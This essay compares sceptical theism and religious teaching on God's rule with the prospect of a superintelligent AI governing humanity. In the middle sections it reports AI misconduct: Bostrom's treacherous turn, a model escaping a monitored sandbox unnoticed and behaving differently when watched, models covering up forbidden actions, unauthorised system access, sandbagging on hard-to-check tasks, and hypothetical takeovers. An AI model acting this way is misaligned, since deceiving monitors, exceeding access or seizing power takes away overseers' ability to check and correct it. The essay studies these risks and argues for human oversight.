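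Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates this with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and announces that it is free of bacteria. He can't know that by looking, because a contaminated needle would have looked the same. In the same way, if God had a reason for letting the fawn die, we probably couldn't see it. A novice at chess often can't see why a grandmaster made a move, and the gap between us and God is much larger. According to an older version of the entry, most sceptical theists think that evil does not count against God's existence at all.

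Suppose an AI that runs a country's hospitals lets several thousand people die of a disease it could treat, and doesn't explain why. Its defenders point out that it is far more intelligent than we are and may be preventing a worse epidemic thirty years from now. They may be right, but they could have said this about anything it did. An event is evidence against a ruler's benevolence only if it is more likely under a bad ruler than under a good one. If we have no idea how often a benevolent superintelligence would let patients die, we can't use these deaths, or even a famine or a massacre, to judge whether this one is benevolent.

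The same reasoning would stop good deeds from counting in the AI's favour. If it cured the disease, it might be keeping people healthy for some purpose of its own that they could not guess. People would be left with whatever opinion of the AI they held before it came to power.

Many believers can accept this in God's case because their confidence in him never depended on weighing good events against bad ones. But if God can have hidden reasons for allowing anything, he might also have hidden reasons for deceiving people. Most believers expect eternal life only because they think he has promised it, so critics ask how a sceptical theist can rely on the promise. The AI's subjects would find this question harder to answer. If the AI assured them that the deaths were for the best, they would have only its word for it and no theory implying that it must be honest.

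Critics also argue that sceptical theists have no reason to relieve suffering. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), describes a walker who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If the child's suffering may be necessary for some greater good, the walker seems to have no more reason to untie her than to leave her there. Some sceptical theists answer that God has commanded people to help. Others answer that the good may lie in God leaving the matter to us, as a parent lets a son risk a bad mark so that he learns to do his homework without being forced. The second answer would work for an AI only if it left things to people, which would include letting a nurse in its hospitals treat patients it had given up on.

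We sometimes trust people whose reasons we can't follow. A patient lets a surgeon operate on her even though she doesn't understand the operation, because other patients have recovered and other doctors would have noticed if they hadn't. The surgeon earned this trust in cases where someone could check the results, and an AI would have to earn it the same way.

### Testing an AI before it has power

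A defender of the argument can reply that an AI might be easier to trust than God in one respect, since people may test an AI but Deuteronomy forbids them to put God to the test. Developers could put the AI through thousands of simulated crises and give it power only if it behaved well in all of them. Its record might then justify some trust when it later did something puzzling.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom anticipated this reply in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, and could show its real goals once it was too strong to stop. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". Danaher noticed that Bostrom's argument mirrors sceptical theism. Sceptical theists deny that we can infer real evil from apparent evil, and Bostrom makes the same point about benevolence.

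Danaher thought the idea led to one of two uncomfortable conclusions. If an AI can hide its abilities as well as its goals, then a machine of 2015, such as a self-driving car, might already have been secretly waiting to act. If that is absurd, we should go back to trusting careful tests; otherwise, we should worry even more than Bostrom did and shut down AI research. Danaher did not choose between these conclusions, but he pointed out that scepticism is easier to justify about an AI than about God. If God made everything, then everything we see is some evidence of what he intends, whereas we see an AI only in the artificial situations we put it in.

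A position between these two is possible, because the value of a test depends on how easily a bad AI could pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the AIs a company might build are benevolent and that 99% of those would pass. If only 10% of the others would pass, an AI that passes has a 71% chance of being benevolent. If 90% of the others would pass, the chance is 22%, and the company has learned almost nothing. The car of 2015 did not detect that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was informative. A superintelligence would probably know it was being tested, so its good behaviour would be weaker evidence.

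Current tests are already becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that alignment is not solved and that several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

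In one of the institute's experiments, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an AI can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, running without its safeguards, escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But 凤凰网 also reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, which is the ability a treacherous turn would require.

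Jack Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, studying what goes on inside AI models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have sometimes tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He also worries that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes such behaviour harder to catch. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If these methods became reliable, people could examine an AI's thoughts before letting it rule, somewhat as God is supposed to examine human thoughts, and a pass would be much stronger evidence that the AI could be trusted.

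Other evidence is more encouraging for the defender. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods greatly reduced the faults, also worked on larger models, and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), thought that most current models were pretty well aligned, though he was still very worried about future systems. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection over what a median human would want.

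These results do not help much in deciding who should rule. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, and no benchmark can measure what an AI would do once nobody could remove it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AIs as barely trying on tasks whose results are very hard to check, and few tasks have results harder to check than governing humanity for a thousand years. An AI with a good but uncertain record can still do much useful work if people watch it and can withdraw it when it goes wrong, but permanent rule would remove that safeguard.

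### Whether an AI that seized power would be good

The AI in P4 took control without first passing anyone's test, but it might still be benevolent if intelligence leads to goodness. Danaher has some sympathy for this view. He thinks that if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them. He notes that the philosopher Richard Swinburne has argued that a being who knew everything might have to be perfectly good. A believer who agrees with Swinburne about God may be tempted to think that a superintelligence would be very good because it would know a great deal.

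Bostrom holds instead that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He adds that most goals would give an AI a reason to acquire resources, including ones that people need to live. His view seems more plausible, at least for beings that don't know everything. A fraudster may understand that fraud is wrong, and more intelligence would only make him better at committing it.

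Even if intelligence did lead to goodness, P4 would face another difficulty. Morally, people should plausibly decide for themselves how they live, at least normally. An AI that knew and cared about this would rarely seize power, so seizing power would be evidence that an AI was not benevolent.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 AIs are able to take over, and half of them are benevolent. 2% of the benevolent ones would do so against human wishes, perhaps to stop a nuclear war, and so would 50% of the others. That makes 10 benevolent takeovers and 250 others, so only about 4% of takeovers would be benevolent. If the other AIs killed everyone in 200 of their 250 takeovers, people would survive 60 takeovers in all, of which 17% would be benevolent. Survival would therefore make benevolence more likely, but survivors should still expect the AI to be indifferent to them or worse.

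These numbers are invented, but real incidents give some idea of why an AI might break rules to get what it wants. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and in August the UK institute reported a similar incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames the company's own security, along with motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An AI that took over the world for reasons like these would not be doing it for people's good.

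### How much the religious premise matters if P4 is false

A believer who accepts C1 might still wonder what difference it should make to her view of AI risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a future in which humanity rules itself is worth 100, life under an AI that is indifferent to people is worth 20, and extinction is worth 0. A secular reader who cares a lot about self-determination might value life under a benevolent AI at 40, while a believer who accepts C1 might value it at 90. Someone who was sure that nothing of value would be lost should say 100, so 90 allows for a little doubt.

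The average value of surviving under an AI depends on what share of the surviving worlds have a benevolent ruler:

| Share with a benevolent ruler | Secular reader | Believer who accepts C1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 23.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 55 |

In the first row, for example, the believer's average is 95% of 20 plus 5% of 90. The two readers disagree by 50 points about life under a benevolent AI, but their averages differ by only 2.5 points when one surviving world in twenty has such a ruler, and by 25 points when half do.

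Suppose that a company could build a superintelligence at once, with the same odds as in the first example of this kind: 10% for extinction, 30% for survival under AI rule and 60% for self-rule. This time, the AI may or may not be benevolent. A slower and safer project would be worth 75. If 5% of AI-ruled worlds have a benevolent ruler, building at once is worth about 66 to the secular reader and 67 to the believer, so both should prefer to wait. If 50% do, it is worth 69 to the secular reader and 76.5 to the believer, so only the believer should want the company to go ahead. Her preference changes when the share reaches about 43%. If the slower project were worth only 70, it would change at about 19%, which is still above the 17% in the earlier example.

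So a believer's acceptance of C1 makes a large difference only if P4 or something near it is true, and belief in God gives her no evidence about whether it is. Another religious belief could matter more. If she thinks that God would go on caring for people under an indifferent AI, she might value life there at 40 instead of 20, which would raise her average in the first row from 23.5 to 42.5. She would be relying on God to look after people despite their ruler, and would not have to think that the AI resembled God at all.

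## Religious limits on rulers other than God

Many believers would reject P2, the demand that they judge similar rulers alike, because their religion forbids them to treat any ruler as comparable to God. Jews, Christians and Muslims have often treated their duty to obey God as a reason to obey other rulers less. But they have also obeyed kings, priests and caliphs in God's name, so accepting God's rule could make people more or less ready to accept another superior ruler.

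### Idols and their makers

Idolatry means giving a created thing the worship, trust or obedience owed to God alone. The Ten Commandments forbid the Israelites to have other gods, and Muslims regard *shirk*, treating anything as God's partner, as the gravest sin. The Vatican has warned that people could make an idol of AI.

In Isaiah 44, a woodworker cuts down a tree and burns half of it to warm himself and bake bread. He carves the other half into a human figure and prays to it for help, not realizing that he is worshipping a block of wood. The USCCB's *Isaiah* notes that this satire reverses the biblical account of God making people in his image, since the man makes a god in human form.

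Some of Isaiah's mockery of idols would not apply to a superintelligent AI. He says that idols know nothing, and he challenges other gods to foretell the future, which a superintelligence might do well. But the ban on idols does not depend on their being useless. The USCCB's *Deuteronomy* also forbids worship of the sun and moon, which people did not make and which farmers depend on. Another passage warns against prophets who tell people to follow other gods, even if their predictions come true.

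Isaiah's joke about the woodworker who worships an idol he carved applies better, because the idol contains only what he put into it. If people trained an AI and then asked it what they ought to value, the answer might be one its makers had chosen. In a story about Daniel included in Catholic and Orthodox Bibles, the king of Babylon believes that the idol Bel eats the food he leaves for it every night. Daniel scatters ashes on the temple floor, and in the morning the footprints show that the priests and their families have been coming in through a secret door to eat the food. People who obeyed an AI might likewise be serving the interests of the company that ran it.

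Biblical writers often compare idolatry to adultery, and the comparison gives a reason to doubt P2. A wife owes her husband faithfulness because of a promise and a shared history, so she does not owe it to every other man who is equally kind and clever. If a believer's loyalty to God is like this, an AI could match God in every quality and still have no claim to that loyalty.

A defender of the argument can answer that P2 is about whether a ruler takes anything of value from people, which has little to do with loyalty. An Israelite could be faithful to God and live well under a Persian governor. The ban on idols rules out treating an AI as God, but believers need a further reason to object to an AI that governs them without asking for worship.

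### Gideon, Samuel and the request for a king

Two biblical stories are directly about government. In the first, from the USCCB's *Judges*, Gideon defeats the Midianites with three hundred men, and the Israelites ask him to found a dynasty. He refuses for himself and his son, because "The LORD must rule over you." He then asks each of them for a gold ring from the plunder and makes an ephod, a priestly object that Israelites elsewhere in the Bible use to get answers from God. The Israelites start worshipping it as an idol.

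Gideon refused to rule, but Zogbo and Ogden (2019) note in *Translation commentary on Judges 8:23* that, ironically, one of his sons went on to do so. That son, Abimelech, murdered his brothers to gain power.

In the USCCB's *1 Samuel*, the elders of Israel ask the prophet Samuel for a king because his sons, whom he appointed judges, take bribes. People who want AI to govern often have a similar complaint about human officials. God tells Samuel that the people are not rejecting him but "rejecting me as their king". Samuel then warns the people that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters as cooks and their best fields for his officials, and that they will become his slaves. He adds that God will not answer when they cry out because of the king they have chosen. The people still insist on a king, and God tells Samuel to give them one.

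Samuel lists practical harms, such as the king taking people's daughters as cooks and seizing their vineyards. A benevolent AI might do none of these things, and it would not need cooks or vineyards. God's complaint, that the people have rejected him as their king, is harder for such an AI to avoid. He makes it before the king has done anything wrong, so it would seem to apply to a good king too.

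But God grants the request for a king, and in the next chapters he chooses Saul to save the people from the Philistines. The USCCB's editors explain that 1 Samuel gives two or three perspectives on the same events. Jewish commentators have accordingly disagreed about whether God commanded the appointment of a king. Maimonides, in the twelfth century, counted it among God's commandments. Isaac Abravanel, who had served the kings of Portugal and Spain, thought that God merely permitted it.

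### Refusing orders

In the USCCB's *Acts of the Apostles*, the high priest's council forbids the apostles to teach about Jesus. The apostles answer, "We must obey God rather than men." The council has them flogged, but they go on teaching. They disobey this one order without trying to overthrow the council.

Muslims have a similar principle in a hadith, a report of what Muhammad said or did. According to *Musnad 'Ali Ibn Abi Talib*, he taught that people owe no obedience to any created being if it means disobeying God. In a related report, a commander loses his temper with his men, reminds them that Muhammad told them to obey him, and orders them to build a fire and jump in. They collect the wood but hesitate, because they had followed Muhammad to escape hellfire. Muhammad later tells them that if they had gone in they would never have come out, because obedience is required only in what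 is good.

In April 2026, Father Paolo Benanti, the Muslim scholar Yasir Qadhi and Rabbi Amichai Lau-Lavie wrote in Deseret News about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They cited the hadith, along with Jewish and Catholic teaching on conscience, to defend a right to refuse. They were defending an AI company against a government, but a believer could use the same principle to refuse an order from an AI.

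This principle limits rulers but does not determine who should rule. If an AI never ordered anyone to do wrong, a believer who followed the hadith strictly would never have a reason to disobey the AI. But she would still need to be able to disobey. The soldiers were saved because they stopped to look at the fire and think, which people could not do if an AI steered them without their noticing.

### Barmen and Qutb against total rule

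Some believers have objected to how much power a ruler has, as well as to particular orders. After Hitler took power in 1933, a movement called the "German Christians" tried to bring the Protestant churches into line with Nazism, and some of its members believed God had sent him. Their opponents met at Barmen in May 1934 and adopted *The Barmen Declaration* (Confessional Synod of the German Evangelical Church, 1934). According to Christianity Today, 139 delegates attended, and the Swiss theologian Karl Barth was the declaration's main author.

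The synod rejected the idea that any area of life belongs to "other lords" instead of Christ. It also denied that the state could become the "single and totalitarian order of human life". Yet it accepted that God had given the state the task of providing for justice and peace, within the limits of human judgment and ability. A Christian who agrees could let an AI run the courts or the police and still object if it set out to direct everything, which a superintelligence would be far better able to do than any government of 1934.

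The synod was defending the church more than it was attacking Hitler's government. It assured readers that it did not oppose the unity of the German nation, and it did not mention the persecution of Jews, an omission Barth later regretted. Both sides in this dispute believed that God ruled over history, but some concluded that Germany therefore needed no other lord, while others concluded that God had sent Hitler to be one.

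Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian writer whom Nasser's government hanged in 1966, argued in *Milestones* (1964) that sovereignty belongs to God alone, so people who let others make their laws are treating those others as gods. The Qur'an accuses Jews and Christians of taking their rabbis and monks as lords. According to a hadith Qutb relied on, they did this by letting the clergy decide what was permitted and forbidden. He thought democracies, communist states and the Muslim governments of his day were guilty of the same thing. He presented submission to God as liberation from servitude to other people.

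On this view P2 has the inference backwards, since accepting God's rule is a reason to reject anyone else's. But someone has to interpret and enforce God's law. The caliph Ali faced this problem in the seventh century, when rebels declared that judgment belongs to God alone. He is said to have replied that their words were true but misused, because people need a ruler of some kind. A later book attributed to Hasan al-Hudaybi, who led Qutb's own organisation, the Muslim Brotherhood, argued that God had left people free to make laws on many matters.

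Qutb's doctrine would exclude an AI that made laws. It might not exclude one that only applied God's law and never took bribes or forgot a precedent. Such an AI might look more acceptable than a parliament. But God's law does not settle every case, and an interpreter nobody could correct would have most of the power that Qutb wanted to keep for God.

### Humanity's charge over the earth

Religious people can object to AI rule on the grounds that God has already put human beings in charge, even if they don't think of the AI as an idol. In Genesis 1:26–28, God makes human beings in his image, gives them dominion over the fish, birds and other animals, and tells them to fill the earth and subdue it.

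Governor Wes Moore of Maryland had this passage in mind when he objected to AI in an Axios interview published on November 25, 2026. Asked why so many people hate AI, he said that God gave dominion over land, air and sea to humanity, "not to robots" (Curi, 2026, *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us*). According to The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026), he concluded that people are afraid of losing control. He also praised Maryland's use of AI to make sure children receive summer food benefits, but wanted "human-led and human-driven" guardrails.

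Moore was explaining what voters feel, and he didn't say why the gift of dominion would stop people from passing it on. People have long cited the verse in arguments about government. Robert Filmer, a seventeenth-century defender of absolute monarchy, thought God had made Adam ruler of the world, people included, and that kings had inherited his power. Locke replied that God gave dominion to humanity in common, and only over animals. Moore's reading is close to Locke's, but Locke was arguing against a human king.

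A better argument starts from the idea that people hold the earth in trust. Someone looking after a friend's house may hire a plumber but may not give the house away. Locke, who regarded people as God's property, similarly argued that they cannot sell themselves into slavery. On this view, people may hand tasks to an AI, as Moore's state has done, but may not permanently hand over responsibility for the world. The argument applies even if the AI is kind and everyone votes for it, so it counts against C1 as well as C2.

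A defender of AI rule might argue that if humans are stewards of God's world and keep damaging it, they ought to find a better steward. Their failures are a good reason to get help from a highly capable AI, but they would still need to be able to dismiss it, and they might need to consult God first.

In verse 2:30 of the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifah* on earth. According to *Tazkirul Quran*, a modern commentary, the word literally means someone who takes another's place, and it came to mean a person invested with power. Many classical commentators thought the verse meant only that human generations would succeed one another. Others take it to mean that people are God's deputies. In J. M. Rodwell's translation, on al-quran.info, God says he will place "one in my stead on earth".

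The angels object that human beings will spread corruption and shed blood, while they themselves praise God. God answers that he knows what they do not. If the verse is about deputies, God chose human beings over the better-behaved angels. The argument that a peaceful AI should replace violent human rulers is much like the angels' objection, which God overruled.

God announces Adam's appointment as deputy before teaching him the names of all things, which the angels turn out not to know. Adam's knowledge therefore looks more like training for the job than the reason he got it. This weakens the argument that an AI would have a claim to replace people as God's deputy if it knew far more than they did.

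### Rulers whom God appoints

Other texts seem to tell believers to accept whatever ruler they have. In the USCCB's *Romans*, Paul writes that there is no authority except from God and that anyone who resists the authorities resists what God has appointed. Those authorities were Roman, and no Christian had chosen them. If God establishes every power that exists, he would also have established an AI that seized control, whatever its goals.

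Most Christians have seen limits to the obedience Paul calls for in Romans 13. The USCCB's editors think the chapter gives Caesar no right to obedience that would override God's prior claim. In 1750 the Boston minister Jonathan Mayhew pointed out that Paul also describes the ruler as God's servant for people's good, and argued that the passage therefore gives people no duty to obey a tyrant. On Mayhew's reading, Romans 13 could support obedience to an AI only if it governed well.

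Isaiah offers a more surprising precedent a few verses after the woodworker. God calls Cyrus, the Persian king who conquered Babylon and let the exiled Jews go home, his shepherd. Chapter 45 in the Holy See's *New American Bible* (2002) calls Cyrus God's "anointed", a title that had belonged to Israel's own kings, although he does not know God. Isaiah answers anyone who objects that clay does not question the potter. If God can use such a ruler, it is hard to see why he could not use a machine.

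A ruler can be useful to God without being good, though. Cyrus was welcome because he let the exiles go home, but earlier in Isaiah, God uses Assyria to punish Israel and then punishes Assyria for its arrogance, asking whether an axe should boast over the man who swings it.

European kings claimed more than Cyrus did. In 1610 James I told the English Parliament that kings sit on God's throne and that God himself calls them gods. He seems to have had Psalm 82 in mind, in which God calls some unjust judges gods but says they will die like any man. Even James thought that kings would have to answer to God. His subjects could expect him to die and be judged, but an AI might never die and might not fear God.

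People can also obey a ruler as God's appointee while regarding his rule as a disaster. The prophet Jeremiah told the kingdoms around Judah to submit to Nebuchadnezzar of Babylon, because God had given him their lands for a time. Jeremiah wore a wooden yoke as a sign of the servitude this meant. Al-Ghazali, the theologian who compared perfect trust in God to a corpse's passivity, also advised Muslims to put up with rulers who lacked the proper qualifications. He compared this to eating carrion, which is forbidden but better than starving. A believer who accepted an AI's seizure of power for reasons like these would agree that people should submit to it, but would not agree with C2 that they had suffered no grave loss.

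### Whether an AI could be God's deputy

Religious people often defer to other humans on matters they could in principle judge for themselves. In Deuteronomy 17, people with a difficult legal case must take it to the priests or the judge and follow the decision exactly, on pain of death. The Qur'an tells Muslims to obey God, the Messenger and those in authority among them. Catholics believe that the pope can teach without error under certain conditions, and Twelver Shia Muslims believe that God protected their twelve imams from sin and error. People with these beliefs are used to the idea of a guide who knows better than they do, so they might find it easier to think of an AI that way.

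Before believers defer to a wise ruler, they ask whether God has appointed him, and most traditions have fairly definite ideas about how one would know. In Deuteronomy, a king must be an Israelite chosen by God. He may not collect many horses, many wives or much silver and gold. He must copy out God's law and read it all his life, so that he does not exalt himself over his kindred. The USCCB's editors think his main task is to be a model Israelite.

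Deuteronomy requires Israel's king to be an Israelite and to write out a copy of the law. An AI could copy the law, but it has no kin and so could not meet the first requirement. The rule against acquiring many horses would be an even greater obstacle, since it limits the king's army. A superintelligence that nobody could remove would have the kind of power that Deuteronomy tells the king not to accumulate.

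The eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi required a Sunni caliph to be just, learned, brave, sound in body and judgment, and descended from Muhammad's tribe. An AI might do well on learning and judgment, but it could not meet the requirement of descent. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, is said to have told the Muslims on taking office that he was not the best of them, and that they owed him no obedience if he disobeyed God. Twelver Shia Muslims expect their ruler to be the best of people, but they believe that each imam named his successor by God's command and that the twelfth is still alive and in hiding. A Catholic bishop must be ordained by another bishop, and the Church ordains only baptised men.

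God could presumably make an exception, as he did for Cyrus, but believers would need a way to know that he had. Isaiah's audience learned of God's choice from a prophet. Muslims hold that Muhammad was the last prophet, so no later prophet could announce that God had chosen an AI. The Barmen synod similarly rejected attempts to treat new events and powers as God's revelation. Miracles would be weak evidence, since Jesus warns in the Gospels that false prophets will perform great signs, and Christians who believe the Antichrist is coming think he will be impressive too.

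An AI's success would be even weaker evidence that God approved of its rule. When the council in Acts wants to kill the apostles, a teacher named Gamaliel advises it to wait. He reasons that the movement will collapse if it is merely human, and that nobody will be able to stop it if it comes from God. His advice saved the apostles' lives, but an AI that had made itself impossible to overthrow would pass his test whatever its goals were.

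So an AI could hold a limited office without conflicting with most of these traditions, much as a foreign judge might. But it could hardly count as God's deputy, whose word believers must take as God's, without a new sign from God.

### Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor

The hardest case for a believer is a ruler who takes away people's freedom to make them happy. Fyodor Dostoevsky imagined one in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov, who cannot accept a world in which children suffer, tells his devout brother Alyosha a story set in sixteenth-century Seville. Christ returns and raises a dead girl, and the crowd recognises him. The Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal of nearly ninety who had burned almost a hundred heretics the day before, has Christ arrested and visits his cell at night.

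The Inquisitor complains that Christ asked too much of people. In the Gospels, the devil tempts Christ to turn stones into bread, to throw himself off the temple so that angels will catch him, and to accept power over all the kingdoms of the world. Christ refuses each time. The Inquisitor thinks Christ should have agreed, because most people are too weak for freedom and want someone to feed them, amaze them and tell them what to do. He says the Church has therefore "corrected" Christ's work, and now gives people bread and certainty in his name and even allows them to sin. He says people will be as happy as children, and only the rulers, who know the secret that they have gone over to the devil's side, will suffer.

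The Inquisitor says he will burn Christ in the morning. Christ, who has not spoken, kisses the old man on the lips. The Inquisitor shudders, opens the door and tells him never to come back. Ivan says the kiss glows in the old man's heart, but the old man keeps to his idea.

Readers have never agreed on whether the Inquisitor or Christ wins the argument. Alyosha protests that the story praises Jesus, though Ivan seems to have meant it as an accusation. D. H. Lawrence thought the Inquisitor's criticism of Christ was unanswerable, and that Dostoevsky knew it. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev read the story as a defence of freedom against every system, religious or socialist, that would trade it for comfort. Dostoevsky intended the next part of the novel, about the monk Zosima, to answer Ivan, but worried that it might not be enough. Ivan tells the story and Christ says nothing in it,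 so readers have to work out most of Christ's case themselves.

If Berdyaev is right, a Christian can accept Christ's rule and reject the Inquisitor's because Christ, unlike the Inquisitor, leaves people free. She can then offer this against P2 as a relevant difference that does not depend on who made the world. If Lawrence is right, most people would be better off under the Inquisitor, and a kind AI could rule in his place without burning heretics.

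The people of Seville are believers too, and they obey the Inquisitor because they think they are obeying Christ. When he orders Christ's arrest, the crowd steps aside for his guards, even though it has just watched a miracle. Their faith makes them easier to rule because they have learned to take one man's word for what God wants.

The Inquisitor also lies to the people he rules, which makes him easier to condemn. Suppose an AI fed everyone and made all the difficult decisions, and was open about doing so, without mentioning God. A believer who still objected would have to say that people need their freedom even when it leaves them hungry and unhappy. Ivan would ask her how many children should go hungry to preserve that freedom.

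## The Catholic Church on AI as idol and master

The Catholic Church has published a fuller official response to AI than any other religious body. In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, with Pope Francis's approval. It favourably quotes Berdyaev, who read the Inquisitor's story as a defence of freedom: "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine." Francis's successor, Leo XIV, then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, and it carries more weight than a note.

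### An idol that answers

In paragraph 104 of the note, the Vatican worries that people who have lost touch with God may turn to AI for meaning or fulfilment. Paragraph 105 calls it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place, and cites the biblical commandments against idols.

The Vatican also thinks AI may be more seductive than older idols. Psalm 115 mocks idols for having mouths that cannot speak. People who prayed to a statue had to imagine its answer, whereas a chatbot gives a sympathetic reply within seconds to a woman who asks whether to leave her husband. The note also refers to the book of Revelation, where a beast gives breath to an image so that it can talk and have people killed for refusing to worship it. This image is the biblical idol closest to an AI that seizes power, since most of the others can't do anything.

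The Vatican calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" because people design it, train it on what people have written and keep it running. On this view, anyone who worships AI is really worshipping humanity and ends up enslaved to humanity's work. "Pale" would be an odd word for a superintelligence, which might discover things no person had known, but people would still have made it.

An AI could also rule without wanting worship. The note seems to cover some of these cases, because it warns against turning to AI as a greater "Other" with which to share "existence and responsibilities". This stretches the idea of idolatry, since people often share responsibilities with doctors and accountants. Paragraph 111 contains a better argument, that only human beings can be morally responsible. If so, a government that lets an AI choose which hospitals to close is still responsible for the closures.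 People who gave an AI permanent power would be responsible for that decision but could no longer correct what followed.

The Vatican takes seriously the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but it worries more about people deliberately misusing AI, because it regards AI as an extension of human power.

### Babel and the walls of Jerusalem

Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical on May 15, 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Exactly 135 years earlier, Leo XIII had issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers and industrial capitalism that began modern Catholic social teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* came out on May 25 and is more than 42,000 words long.

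In paragraphs 7–10, Leo compares two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis 11, people who all speak one language start building Babel, a city with a tower meant to reach heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and scatters them. In the book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court goes to Jerusalem to rebuild its ruined walls, and each family or trade repairs a section. Leo associates Babel with power and self-sufficiency, and Jerusalem with people who put God at the centre, share responsibility, and repair their relationships before the walls.

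Leo wants people to develop AI in the second way. One of his principles is subsidiarity, leaving decisions to the smallest body that can make them well. Catholics have often used it against overbearing governments. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, he points out that the large companies that in practice set the conditions of everyday life have replaced the state as the highest level of power in the digital world.

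Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTMH*, found both stories confusing and thought Leo's use of Babel made several good things look bad. He has a point, because the builders in Genesis 11 say to one another, "Come, let us build", and the chapter mentions no ruler or forced labor. That makes it a poor warning about a few people imposing their plans on everyone else. But the builders' agreement makes the story more useful against C1, the conclusion that some AI rule would take nothing of value from people. If everyone on earth voted to put an AI in charge, a believer could answer that everyone at Babel had agreed too.

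Nehemiah's story is also more complicated than Leo's contrast suggests. Nehemiah rebuilt the wall with permission and timber from the Persian king, whom nobody in Jerusalem had chosen. A defender of AI rule might say that people could likewise run their own towns and repair their own walls under a good AI. But later in the book, with the wall finished and a fairly tolerant king in power, the people complain in prayer that they are slaves in their own land because its harvest goes to the foreign kings God has set over them.

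### Who decides what a moral AI believes

AI companies try to "align" their models with human values. In paragraph 107, Leo argues that this is not enough unless people can openly discuss which values the models get. Otherwise, he warns, the people who control AI will build their own moral vision into it as an "invisible infrastructure". He says "a more moral AI is not enough" if only a few people decide what counts as moral, and he wants political involvement that can slow things down. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) interprets this passage as a reference to companies such as Anthropic that have written ethical constitutions for their models.

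Suppose five engineers choose one AI's values in an afternoon, while another AI gets its values from years of debate in every country. The values happen to be identical, so the two AIs would always make the same decisions. If all that matters is how well people fare, there is no reason to prefer the second AI. Leo could reply that five engineers would probably have got something wrong, which is true in practice but is only a reason to check their work.

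Leo seems to have a further reason, because he also wants communities to be able "to participate and ask questions". If people are entitled to a say, the engineers wronged them even though the values turned out to be right. The other AI would also wrong people if its rule were permanent, because nobody born after it took power could reopen the debate.

Catholics accept the Ten Commandments although nobody voted on them, because they don't think of God's goodness as somebody's opinion. An AI's values, by contrast, would start out as the choice of the people who trained it. A majority vote on those values wouldn't by itself satisfy Leo, who wants people to judge them by "shared standards of social justice". He would hardly accept an AI whose users had voted for it to neglect the disabled.

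### Technical power and God's grace

The encyclical's best-known demand is that people "disarm" AI. Leo means freeing it from the mentality of armed competition, which he finds in business as well as in war. He wants people to stop AI from dominating humanity, not to give it up. An essay in Just Tech similarly interprets disarming AI as discarding the mentality of domination.

In the same part of the encyclical, paragraph 110, Leo denies that technical power confers the right to govern. He seems to be thinking of companies and governments, but his principle also applies to an AI. Being the world's most capable machine would not give it a right to rule, just as building it would not give its makers one.

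Leo also criticises transhumanism and posthumanism, which he says treat progress as surpassing the human condition. Their supporters see illness, old age and vulnerability as things to overcome. Leo answers that people often flourish through their limitations. Still, he claims in paragraphs 127–128 that people do become more than human, through God's grace rather than technology.

Catholics believe that grace, the help God gives freely, lets people share in God's own life. The Catechism quotes the fourth-century bishop Athanasius, who wrote that the Son of God became man "so that we might become God". This hope goes further than transhumanists' hopes, and technology that kept someone healthy for a thousand years would bring them no closer to it.

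Together, these passages show how a Catholic can accept dependence on God and reject rule by machines. If she follows paragraph 110, she doesn't think superior ability gives anyone a right to rule, so she can't be obeying God merely because he is more able than she is, and an AI's ability gives her no reason to obey it. If she follows paragraphs 127–128, she depends on God for something she could never have achieved alone, so she gives up no achievement by doing so. But an AI that governed humanity would take over something people already do for themselves, even if badly.

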